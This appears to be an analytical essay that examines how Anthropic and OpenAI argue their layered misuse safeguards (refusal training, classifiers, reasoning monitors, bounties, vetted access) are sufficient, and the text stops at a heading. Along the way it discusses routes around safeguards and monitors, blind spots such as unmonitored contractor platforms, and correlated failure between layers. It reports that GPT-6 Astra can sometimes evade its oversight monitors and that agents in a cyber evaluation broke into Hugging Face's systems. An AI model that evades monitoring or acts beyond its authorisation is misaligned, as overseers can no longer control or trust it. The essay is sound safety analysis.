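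| Days each jailbreak keeps working | One every 100 days | One every 50 days | One every 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 20% | 40% | 80% |

Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. With a ten-day repair, its estimate holds only if new jailbreaks appear at most once every 50 days. The period that counts also begins when a jailbreak becomes public, not when the company notices it, so ten days of unnoticed use before a ten-day repair would double the share of time that a public jailbreak works.

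Even the lower figure offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one opening. If each day has a 10 per cent chance of being open, independently of the others, the chance of at least one open day in a 60-day project is 1 − 0.9^60, or about 99.8 per cent. If the daily chance were 1 per cent, the attacker would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one open day.

The days are not independent, because a jailbreak that works on Monday will probably work on Tuesday. If new jailbreaks appeared at random, once every 50 days on average, and each worked for five days, a 60-day project would have about a 73 per cent chance of encountering at least one that worked. That is lower than the 99.8 per cent for independent days, but still far too high for the safeguards to count as protection.

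The estimate is reassuring only if attackers need help repeatedly. Suppose an eight-week project requires at least one open day in every week. If each day independently has a 10 per cent chance of being open, the attacker has about a 0.5 per cent chance of completing the project. If the attacker could save all the questions for a single open day, the chance would be 99.7 per cent. Anthropic's claim therefore depends much more on how attackers need to spread out their questions than on whether 10 or 20 per cent of days are open.

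The company's own capability trial gives some support to each side. Two days with Opus 4 without safeguards raised participants' scores about two and a half times, and someone who had six days of unguarded access during a 60-day project would have three times as long. But Anthropic reports that every participant's plan contained critical failures, as one would expect if novices need advice throughout a project.

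In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that an attacker would need sustained help from a model. The attacker may face only one or a few obstacles, and a single conversation could remove one. Anthropic counters that the models' poor strategic judgement limits what anyone can get from one conversation, but thezvi points out that the attacker may lack a particular fact or technique rather than a strategy. Measuring how many separate obstacles a typical novice meets would settle the matter, but neither side has done so.

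By February 2026, Anthropic could compare its estimate with experience. It knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025. If one had appeared every 50 days on average, there should have been five or six in those nine months or so, and having none would have been very unlikely. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, nine months without a jailbreak are compatible with an average of up to about one every 90 days. If each took ten days to repair, a public universal jailbreak would work up to 11 per cent of the time.

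The experience therefore supports the original estimate, provided the company would have noticed a public jailbreak. Anthropic admitted that its contractors might have found nothing in private forums because they failed to get into the right ones. It did not say how long its slow repairs to privately reported jailbreaks took, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the share.

Two people with the same records could also arrive at different shares because they have to judge which jailbreaks to count. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was often unclear whether a jailbreak damaged the model's answers too much to qualify as highly effective. It has since noted that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

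### Where the argument needs layers to fail separately

The published safeguards report never states whether the layers fail independently. The closest passage is a list of measures that Anthropic might add if jailbreaks became too common, which mentions "diverse approaches" such as classifiers that read the model's internal activations and filters that search for fixed patterns of text. Anthropic doesn't use diversity to argue that the existing layers are sufficient.

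This omission matters little for the layers that try to prevent harmful answers. Anthropic assumes almost no protection from refusal training and tests the classifiers together, so it has no separate miss rates to multiply. The difficulty begins when a jailbreak gets past both refusal training and the classifiers. Anthropic then relies on the bug bounty, hired investigators, log review and red-teaming to reveal it. In the accompanying document, Anthropic called log review an "important backstop".

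A backstop has to recognise conversations that the first classifiers have already labelled harmless. More computing power should help, but if both sets of classifiers use the same definition of harm or similar models, they will tend to miss the same conversations. The key measure is how often log review misses jailbreaks that got past the first classifiers. Anthropic had a good way to measure this, since it planned to run its log-review classifiers on the bug bounty's traffic and see how well they identified people who had got through. The 2025 report gives no result, and nine months later the company had given log review a lower priority.

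Investigators do sometimes catch misuse, as in the operations that Anthropic reported disrupting between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of these cases involved models outside its most capable families, Fable and Mythos. Because the cases include only successes, they can't be used to estimate what share of misuse investigators caught.

The original argument about the second route, a private jailbreak, was that the attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before bounty hunters and other researchers did. This assumes that the others would eventually find the same one. If a hundred people each search a different area, they may all miss the attacker's jailbreak.

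In February 2026 Anthropic gave a reason to expect convergence: many jailbreaks "exploit overlapping weaknesses", so repairing a known one may also block unreported ones. Dependence helps the argument here, because each repair blocks more jailbreaks when they are alike. The August report gives some reason to doubt convergence. As thezvi reads it, the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other sources. The bounty programme alone had averaged more than 100 active participants a month, so a skilled team can evidently find jailbreaks that a large group misses, and a similarly skilled attacker might too.

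Anthropic's argument about the third route, buying a private jailbreak, relies most clearly on independence. A seller would have to find the jailbreak early and offer it only to people who would not report it. The would-be attacker would have to be among those people and accept the added risk of detection. Anthropic concluded that "the conjunction of these events" was unlikely. If each of the four conditions had a 30 per cent chance and they were independent, all four would hold 0.8 per cent of the time.

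But some of these conditions make others more likely. A seller who has kept a jailbreak secret will probably choose buyers carefully, and someone who wants a weapon has more reason than most to pay and take the risk. If, to use invented numbers, the first condition had a 30 per cent chance of holding and the others had chances of 80, 50 and 90 per cent once the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 11 per cent of the time. Anthropic may have allowed for such links in its judgement, but it did not discuss them, and readers who see a list of individually unlikely conditions can easily get the impression that all of them holding together is much less likely than any one of them.

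The bounty is a better defence against this route. A seller who keeps a jailbreak secret gives up the reward for reporting it, which was at most $26,000 in 2025 and $45,000 by February 2026. For 50 hours of work, $26,000 comes to $520 an hour. This gives skilled people a reason to report a jailbreak, but a weaker one if a criminal buyer offers more. Anthropic says it watches for signs of such offers.

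### Why argue route by route

Adding up the chances of separate routes has an advantage over multiplying the miss rates of layers, because it doesn't assume independence. The chance that at least one route succeeds can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances. If each of seven routes had a 1 per cent chance, the combined chance could not exceed 7 per cent. If several routes tend to succeed together, the sum overstates the risk, whereas multiplying the miss rates of layers that tend to fail together understates it.

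Arguing each route separately in writing also suits the available evidence. Nobody has counted enough attempted attacks to estimate how often all the layers would miss the same one, and multiplying guesses into a precise figure would hide that. With a written argument, a critic can disagree with one step without rejecting the rest, and the company can identify which changes to monitor. Anthropic listed seven kinds of change that might undermine its case, such as a shift in the number of potential attackers or a black-market price above the bounty, and promised to investigate and correct any serious one within 30 days.

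The sum is reassuring, though, only if each chance is small enough. "Unlikely" might mean 1 per cent or 10 per cent, and seven routes at 10 per cent each could total as much as 70 per cent. The estimate for each route must also be sound, and Anthropic's reasoning about the second and third routes makes assumptions about how failures are related. Most importantly, the list must be complete, because the sum omits the risk from any missing route, however large.

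### What the 2026 policy changed

With version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic moved further towards judging the argument as a whole. It had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue.

For known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, the strong argument the policy recommends will probably require restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" ways to detect and act on misuse quickly, together with a strong case that attackers can't "reliably, sustainably" get around them. The earlier policy called for a series of layers, but under the new wording prevention or detection alone could be enough if the case for it is strong. The word "sustainably" also builds the assumption about lasting help into the standard, so a defence that fails briefly every few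 weeks could still pass.

The new policy separates this recommendation from what Anthropic promises to do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of the policy's industry-wide recommendations were previously the company's own commitments. Anthropic now commits to protections at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, red-teaming, bounties and investigations. It expects to keep meeting the broader standard but does not guarantee it, so it promises particular safeguards and only expects them to be sufficient. In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic said that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible to implement, but this does not show that the standard is sufficient.

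Anthropic now presents its combined judgement in a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after the safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Company experts write it, separate internal reviewers look for gaps, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how the model changes the analysis, either in the model's system card (the document on its abilities and tests) or elsewhere, so a system card can amend the overall judgement without repeating the whole argument. thezvi's account of the Mythos 5 card shows how capabilities and safeguards can change together, with evidence that the model gives considerable help in biology alongside very broad biology classifiers.

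The first Risk Report (February 2026) kept most of the 2025 argument. Anthropic again began with public jailbreaks and then went through the other routes, but there were now eight, and it withheld one from publication. It had tightened some controls, for example by granting exemptions at large organisations to individual employees instead of to everyone. It had begun to run a dedicated bounty before making significant changes to its classifiers, which partly answers the earlier complaint that people had tested a different system. Anthropic concluded that its case was sufficiently strong.

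### The route that was missing

None of the published routes covered the contractor platforms, where both blocking and logging were off. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted in its August report that it had not considered these platforms a source of risk. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models. Vetting, blocking and logging were therefore all weak on these platforms, and testing the classifiers would not have revealed this.

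Anthropic regularly sent identical prompts to its own service and to two cloud providers to check that all three blocked the same content. But this kind of check can find faults only on the systems it includes, and the gap remained until April 2026.

Anthropic based its finding of no clearly concerning misuse on a search by Claude Sonnet 5, which, according to The Next Web, read every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts.

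That is useful evidence, but the search depended on one language model to recognise dangerous conversations, and staff could read only what it flagged. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning again relies on the assumption that attackers need sustained help.

A second incident tested detection. A few contractors obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but a response time measured from the tip would leave out most of the exposure.

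Anthropic concluded from the contractor platforms that similar problems it did not know about had become more likely. It retroactively changed its February rating from very low to low, and thezvi gives the August rating for biological risk as low but not negligible. This is a reasonable correction to an argument that assesses risk route by route, because part of the estimate now has to cover routes that nobody has listed. thezvi goes further and suggests that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have found traffic that never reached them, rather than a clever prompt. If so, the share of days with a public jailbreak measures only part of the time when the safeguards can be bypassed.

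### Numbers for one threat and a new threshold for it

The August report includes some figures of the kind Anthropic avoided in 2025, though they concern the likelihood of an attack with a novel weapon, not how well the safeguards work. According to thezvi, the report estimates that a well-resourced group has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of trying to develop such a weapon, that an attempt has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, and that a group that succeeds has a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade of using the weapon or accidentally releasing it.

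These figures can be multiplied even though the steps are related, because each one is the chance of a step given that the previous step has happened. The product for one group lies between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Where the true figure falls in that range is largely a matter of judgement, and thezvi considers several of the figures too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release. The chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives, so it could change with each new model.

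In May, Anthropic changed the threshold at which its stricter recommendation for novel weapons applies, according to its record of policy changes. In February, the threshold was a model that could significantly help a capable group. The Next Web reports that the threshold is now a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and that Anthropic says its models may give significant help without meeting it. Under the February wording, that admission might have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards met the higher standard.

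Outside review of the misuse argument remains limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but that section is about AI speeding up research, not misuse safeguards. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it did not do so for the August report.

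## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others argue that their safeguards suffice

Anthropic goes through the routes an attacker might take and argues that each is unlikely to succeed. OpenAI also starts from possible routes to harm, but for each one it tries to establish at least one of three claims set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Robustness means that users can't get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. Usage monitoring means that automated systems and staff stop misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable. Trust-based access means that the people who can use the model won't misuse it in that way.

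### What a Safeguards Report has to show

OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each way, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a threshold it has to reach. The Safeguards Report matches safeguards to risks, details how well they work, assesses the remaining risk and notes any limitations.

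Each route needs only one well-supported claim. OpenAI could in principle release a model that refuses very little if it showed that only trustworthy people would have access. But each claim will probably hold only in part, and the framework has no rule for combining partial claims.

This gap became more important in 2025, when OpenAI changed its method. It had previously rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but it abandoned this approach as flawed and moved towards assessing each safeguard. The old method was weak, presumably because a model can fail a capability test by refusing the questions, even if nobody has tried to get past the refusals. But it produced a result for the safeguarded model as a whole, whereas with separate assessments someone still has to judge how much protection the safeguards provide together.

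OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so the people who estimate the risk depend on leadership for their positions. Leadership can decide without the group, and the board can reverse a decision.

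The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 standard did not allow this kind of adjustment because its baseline was fixed. At OpenAI, a set of safeguards that was insufficient one year could become sufficient the next, even if its miss rates stayed the same.

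### How much assurance is enough

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies how bad a harm must be to count as severe, but not how unlikely safeguards must make it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, approves of the kinds of misuse safeguard that OpenAI lists but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The post also calls the standard for High capability, which is that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, "super vague" because it sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous level of capability.

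OpenAI had presented the framework differently on the day of its release, before AI Lab Watch criticised it, announcing "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice. The thresholds for individual safeguards partly support that description. For one product, OpenAI required a classifier to catch at least 95 per cent of biology-related content. But a threshold for one layer doesn't determine how much all the layers together may let through.

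OpenAI's later decisions strengthen the criticism, because it used the same phrase, "sufficiently minimize", to approve safeguards for High biological capability in 2025 and for Critical cyber capability in 2026. A numerical limit on total risk might not have helped much, since nobody has the data to estimate that risk well. OpenAI could still set testable limits, such as the minimum number of hours a skilled team must need to find a universal jailbreak, or the maximum share of jailbroken answers that the monitors may miss.

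### ChatGPT agent, layer by layer

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web, run code and draw on a user's files. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable help with research that could be used for good or harm. A fast topical classifier checks every conversation and passes anything related to biology to a slower reasoning monitor, which determines whether the user may see the answer. Automated systems and specialists also look for accounts to ban.

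| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 87.9% of responses safe |
| Refusal training | High-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of responses safe |
| Topical classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Earlier jailbreaks and borderline cases | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |
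| Account enforcement | Two days of red-team traffic | Staff banned every active red-teamer |

These results come from different test sets, so they can't give a miss rate for the whole stack. That rate would also depend heavily on how often the layers miss the same prompts. The reasoning monitor sees only what the topical classifier passes on, so both have to recognise a dangerous answer before the system blocks it. Suppose the two monitors had checked the difficult prompts, on which refusal training failed 12.1 per cent of the time. If the figures in the table applied and the monitors' errors were unrelated, together they would catch 80.4 per cent of dangerous answers (0.960 × 0.838), less than either catches alone. If their misses were also unrelated to the model's, 2.4 per cent of the prompts would get past all three safeguards. With the greatest possible overlap, 12.1 per cent would.

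OpenAI does not attempt this calculation. It explains that the 12.1 per cent represents cases in which the other safeguards have to provide the protection. Running the monitors on those cases would give a conditional miss rate, but the system card does not report one. The reasoning monitor's test comes closest, because it included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. However, OpenAI mixed these with borderline questions, so the 83.8 per cent is not a result for jailbreaks alone.

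The layers also share a definition of harm. OpenAI used one taxonomy of biological threats to train the model, build the monitors and identify accounts for review. If the taxonomy omits something dangerous, all three safeguards will probably miss it. OpenAI acknowledges that experts disagree about where the boundaries should be, and argues that its policy is more likely to block harmless questions than to allow harmful ones. In testing, about a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged was acceptable, which fits this claim but doesn't rule out gaps in the taxonomy.

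### Attacks on the assembled system

Sixteen people with biosafety-relevant doctorates tested the safeguards on a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent, which already had early versions of the monitors, by trying to get around them. Of their 179 submissions, 16 contained enough dangerous material to exceed OpenAI's internal thresholds. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided after review that its policy allowed the content. A miss rate cannot be calculated from these figures, because the testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth reporting.

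The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks in four rounds of testing. It began with an older model and earlier safeguards, but the attacks later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The tests showed that a skilled, well-informed team could defeat the model and its monitors together, though the testers had advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack, including access to the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. OpenAI fixed all seven jailbreaks and planned to share the updated system with the institute for more testing, but the system card does not report a repeat of the test on the repaired version.

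FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. It found three attacks that got past some layers but not all, and concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models. But it warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which made that monitoring a potential "single point of failure". Having many layers can therefore make a system look safer than it is if most of the protection comes from one of them.

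OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help without special skill at jailbreaking. People with science backgrounds outside biology took one-hour quizzes about producing a toxin or a pathogen, with and without ChatGPT agent. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7 to 50.5 per cent on the toxin quiz and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent on the pathogen quiz. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations. The results are fairly good evidence that the benefit was smaller than that, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

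OpenAI cites this study as evidence that users are unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from a series of harmless-looking answers. The study's one-hour quiz is a poor test of that, because OpenAI assumes in its own threat model that an attacker would question the model for weeks or months.

The enforcement test is more encouraging, since every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for human review. Even people who eventually find a jailbreak may first make many failed attempts that reveal what they are doing. But the red-teamers sent harmful requests intensively over two days, so the test is weak evidence of how well enforcement would catch someone who arrives with a working jailbreak and sends a few questions that the monitors classify as harmless.

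### How OpenAI reached its conclusion

OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but it considers this risk "sufficiently minimized primarily because discovering such jailbreaks will be challenging". It adds that users who try may lose their accounts, and that it expects to find and fix jailbreaks that become public. This argument doesn't require multiplying the layers' miss rates, and OpenAI never states that the layers fail independently.

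How much the layers overlap still matters. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private can avoid the fixes that follow public discovery. Like Anthropic, OpenAI must then recognise misuse in conversations that its real-time monitors have already allowed, and it does not report how often it succeeds.

Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Its evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that causing such harm would be difficult. Testers found seven universal jailbreaks in early versions, so to support "cannot", OpenAI would need to show that similar testers failed against the final version.

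OpenAI based its overall finding on a fuller internal Safeguards Report, which it withheld partly because the details could help attackers. So outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group saw conditional miss rates (how often one layer misses attacks that other layers have also missed) or a more explicit argument about combining the layers.

### Reusing and extending the stack

In August 2025 OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and activated the associated safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards in this way, since most releases should need few new protections. Reuse saves work and lets the company learn from earlier attacks, but a weakness in a shared monitor could affect several products at once.

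By 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on the combination of layers. Its preview of GPT-5.6 said that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse". The model's system card called the safeguard system "more than the sum of its parts" and reported that it blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than the safeguards of earlier models. A system could block more activity because it recognises more attacks, is stricter with everyone or faces more attackers, so the figure doesn't show that ten times fewer attacks got through. OpenAI acknowledged that the new measures could inconvenience harmless users.

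In the preview card, OpenAI argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the chain. These barriers help most if getting past one doesn't make it easier to get past the others. If a project needed five answers and each independently had a 20 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker would get all five about 0.03 per cent of the time. If a universal jailbreak had a 20 per cent chance of opening every step and otherwise opened none, the attacker would get all five 20 per cent of the time. Independence between steps therefore matters as much as independence between layers.

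In cybersecurity, attackers may also get useful help without an obvious jailbreak. thezvi points out in *GPT-5.6* that a request for defensive work can give an attacker much of what they want. A defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find a flaw in the same program, so refusal training and classifiers that judge the request could make the same mistake about who is asking.

### Astra and the Critical level

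GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

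If a model reaches Critical capability, the 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A search found no later version with a Critical standard.

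OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had already begun to tighten its controls after agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

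*Path to Astra* requires Critical safeguards to stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking well-protected targets. The safeguards must also detect and contain seriously harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. These requirements are more specific than a requirement to sufficiently minimise risk, but OpenAI gives no measure of how reliably the safeguards must meet them.

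OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the incident is evidence that those safeguards are strong and that running a capable model without them is dangerous. A claim that a public service's safeguards are sufficient doesn't cover places where they are switched off. Anthropic's contractor platforms had a similar problem.

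### How well Astra refuses

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for refusal training with no other safeguards running. The figures below show how often each model refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later the same month.

| Model | High-risk biology | Severe biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% | 59.0% |
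| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% | 87.5% |

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra could also have learned the style of the attackers used in its training. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models against other attackers that adapted over several turns.

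Refusal training alone can't support the claim that safeguards suffice, because even a high refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each cyber jailbreak had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. This calculation is only illustrative, since real attempts aren't independent and the monitors might stop the attacker first.

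The same table shows how much OpenAI relies on the other layers. Luna failed to refuse 26.2 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts, nearly ten times Astra's 2.7 per cent. OpenAI released both with safeguards for High biological capability. If both releases are acceptable, either the other layers make up for most of the difference or Luna's answers are less useful to an attacker. Testing the monitors on the prompts that Luna failed to refuse would help determine which explanation is right.

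### An attempt to make layers fail separately

The Astra card comes closer than Anthropic's published safeguards report to stating that its safeguard layers are independent. OpenAI trains the model's biological refusals separately from its classifiers and its later checks on conversations, "to decorrelate our safeguards". OpenAI therefore treats correlated failure, the central problem in combining layers, as something a developer has to reduce.

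But decorrelation is only an aim, and the card includes no measurement of whether OpenAI achieved it. Separate training can stop a mistake in one training set from spreading to every layer. A well-disguised request can still be hard for every layer to recognise, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty between requests are enough to make separately built systems fail together. OpenAI states this aim only for biology, although Astra's Critical capability is in cybersecurity.

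Some of the newer monitors are activation classifiers, which look for patterns in Astra's internal activity that suggest it is about to produce something harmful. When a classifier finds one, the system pauses the answer while another monitor checks it. These classifiers may detect a harmful request that careful wording has disguised. But because they depend on Astra's internal activity, an attack that changes how Astra represents the request could affect both its refusal and the classifier, as Alotaibi and Ahmed suggested might happen with their probes.

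OpenAI uses an updated version of its older topical classifiers alongside its activation classifiers, and sends a conversation to the reasoning monitor if any of these classifiers flags it. An attacker therefore has to get past all of them to avoid the reasoning monitor. This improves on a single classifier, although the reasoning monitor still has to recognise the danger before it blocks the answer. OpenAI tested the classifiers and the reasoning monitor together on difficult examples, so it didn't have to guess how their errors combine. The test doesn't measure how they perform on prompts that have already got past Astra's refusals.

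### Red-teaming Astra with its safeguards on

OpenAI tested the assembled system by retrying known jailbreaks, varying them systematically and searching automatically for new ones. The known cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it published the system card.

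One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, counting only the computing used to run the model under attack. The automated attackers could also see Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which should have made jailbreaks easier to find. This is a serious effort, but to show how hard it is for an attacker to find a jailbreak, OpenAI would also need to publish how many it found, how broadly each one worked and how much of the search each required.

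Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. They first looked for techniques that produced prohibited help, then checked whether those techniques left enough of the model's ability intact to matter, so they may still have received some prohibited answers. Unlike ordinary users, they were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. Records of that feedback could show how often a later layer stopped what an earlier one missed, but OpenAI's system card doesn't report this.

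The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests, allowing 95.3 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Astra responded safely to 99.8 per cent of severe biology prompts and 97.0 per cent of dual-use ones. The difference between SecureBio's and OpenAI's results shows how strongly a miss rate depends on who decides what the safeguards should stop. It doesn't prove that Astra often gives dangerous help, because the test sets differ and SecureBio has noted that answers it counts as failures vary in risk.

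### Why cyber attacks leave less time

For biology, OpenAI relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction" for the general public. It is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help, which it calls a hypothesis. Anthropic makes a similar assumption. An attacker's need for repeated help would give both companies time to ban the attacker and repair their safeguards.

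The assumption is weaker for cyber attacks. In one of OpenAI's laboratory tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours, without expert guidance. It took 29 hours to break a browser build that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. If an attacker could keep a jailbreak working for that long, a ban the next day might come too late.

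Long sessions also give real-time monitors many chances to intervene. An attacker would have to keep getting Astra to comply and evade the monitors at every stage, which may be much harder than getting a single answer. OpenAI has good reason to concentrate on this, but it would help to know how often the monitors stop a long attack before it produces a usable exploit. The card's benchmark results for known jailbreaks are relevant, but they can't show how well new ones would work.

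OpenAI's case for Astra also has to cover harmful actions that no user requested. It treats the model's alignment (its tendency to act as intended) as the main protection and adds a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and its actions. These layers could fail together, because a model that takes a harmful action may also try to hide it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instruct it to. Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, so alignment seems to have improved while the monitor became less reliable.

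The monitor's coverage also differs between products. It runs while the agent works, so some harmful actions may happen before it intervenes. For certain requests through OpenAI's API, it can raise an alert but cannot link the requests into one history or pause the conversation automatically. An overall miss rate would have to account for these differences.

### What supports the claim for the public and for vetted users

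Astra's public version relies on the robustness and monitoring claims. The model refuses prohibited cyber work, the monitors block large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and the development of chained exploits, and OpenAI restricts or bans suspicious accounts. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI also applies stricter refusal training, which makes the model reject most cyber requests that could serve either attackers or defenders.

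OpenAI applies the stricter refusals only after it has identified a user as a risk, so a harmful user it fails to detect also faces weaker refusals. Some business customers serve many people through one account. They can attach an identifier for each person so that OpenAI can act against a single user, but this is optional. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may have to either restrict the whole business or let a harmful user continue.

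Vetted users get much more help than those with ordinary access. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to advanced cyber work first, then extend it through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The system card compares how much work Astra completes under ordinary access and under Daybreak Blue.

| Type of cyber work | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
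| Cyber red-teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Refusals and blocking do very little to stop a Daybreak Blue user from creating exploits. OpenAI's claim that its safeguards suffice therefore rests on trust-based access, which works only if OpenAI has admitted the right people and nobody else is using their accounts. Organisations apply for their teams, individuals verify their identities, and individual members have to turn on extra account security. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous categories of help. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests, even with Daybreak Blue.

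OpenAI recognises that a vetted user might lose control of an account or go beyond the agreed work. But it publishes no test of how often the wrong person passes vetting, or how quickly it would notice a stolen account. The assessments of robustness suggested in OpenAI's framework include red-teaming, jailbreak bounties and benchmarks, but the only one suggested for trust-based access is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. The framework also suggests testing whether red-teamers can create accounts undetected, but lists this under monitoring.

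Vetting could still be the best way to separate defenders from attackers, since both may need the same exploit. It also relies on different evidence than a classifier does, so the two should be less likely to miss the same attackers. OpenAI has measured its public layers in detail, but it has published no miss rate for vetting, which gives users access to some of the most sensitive capabilities.

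At OpenAI, people make the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group used the internal Safeguards Report in making its recommendation, and leadership used it in determining that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". The card provides evidence for each part of that decision but no formula for getting from the test results to the conclusion.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

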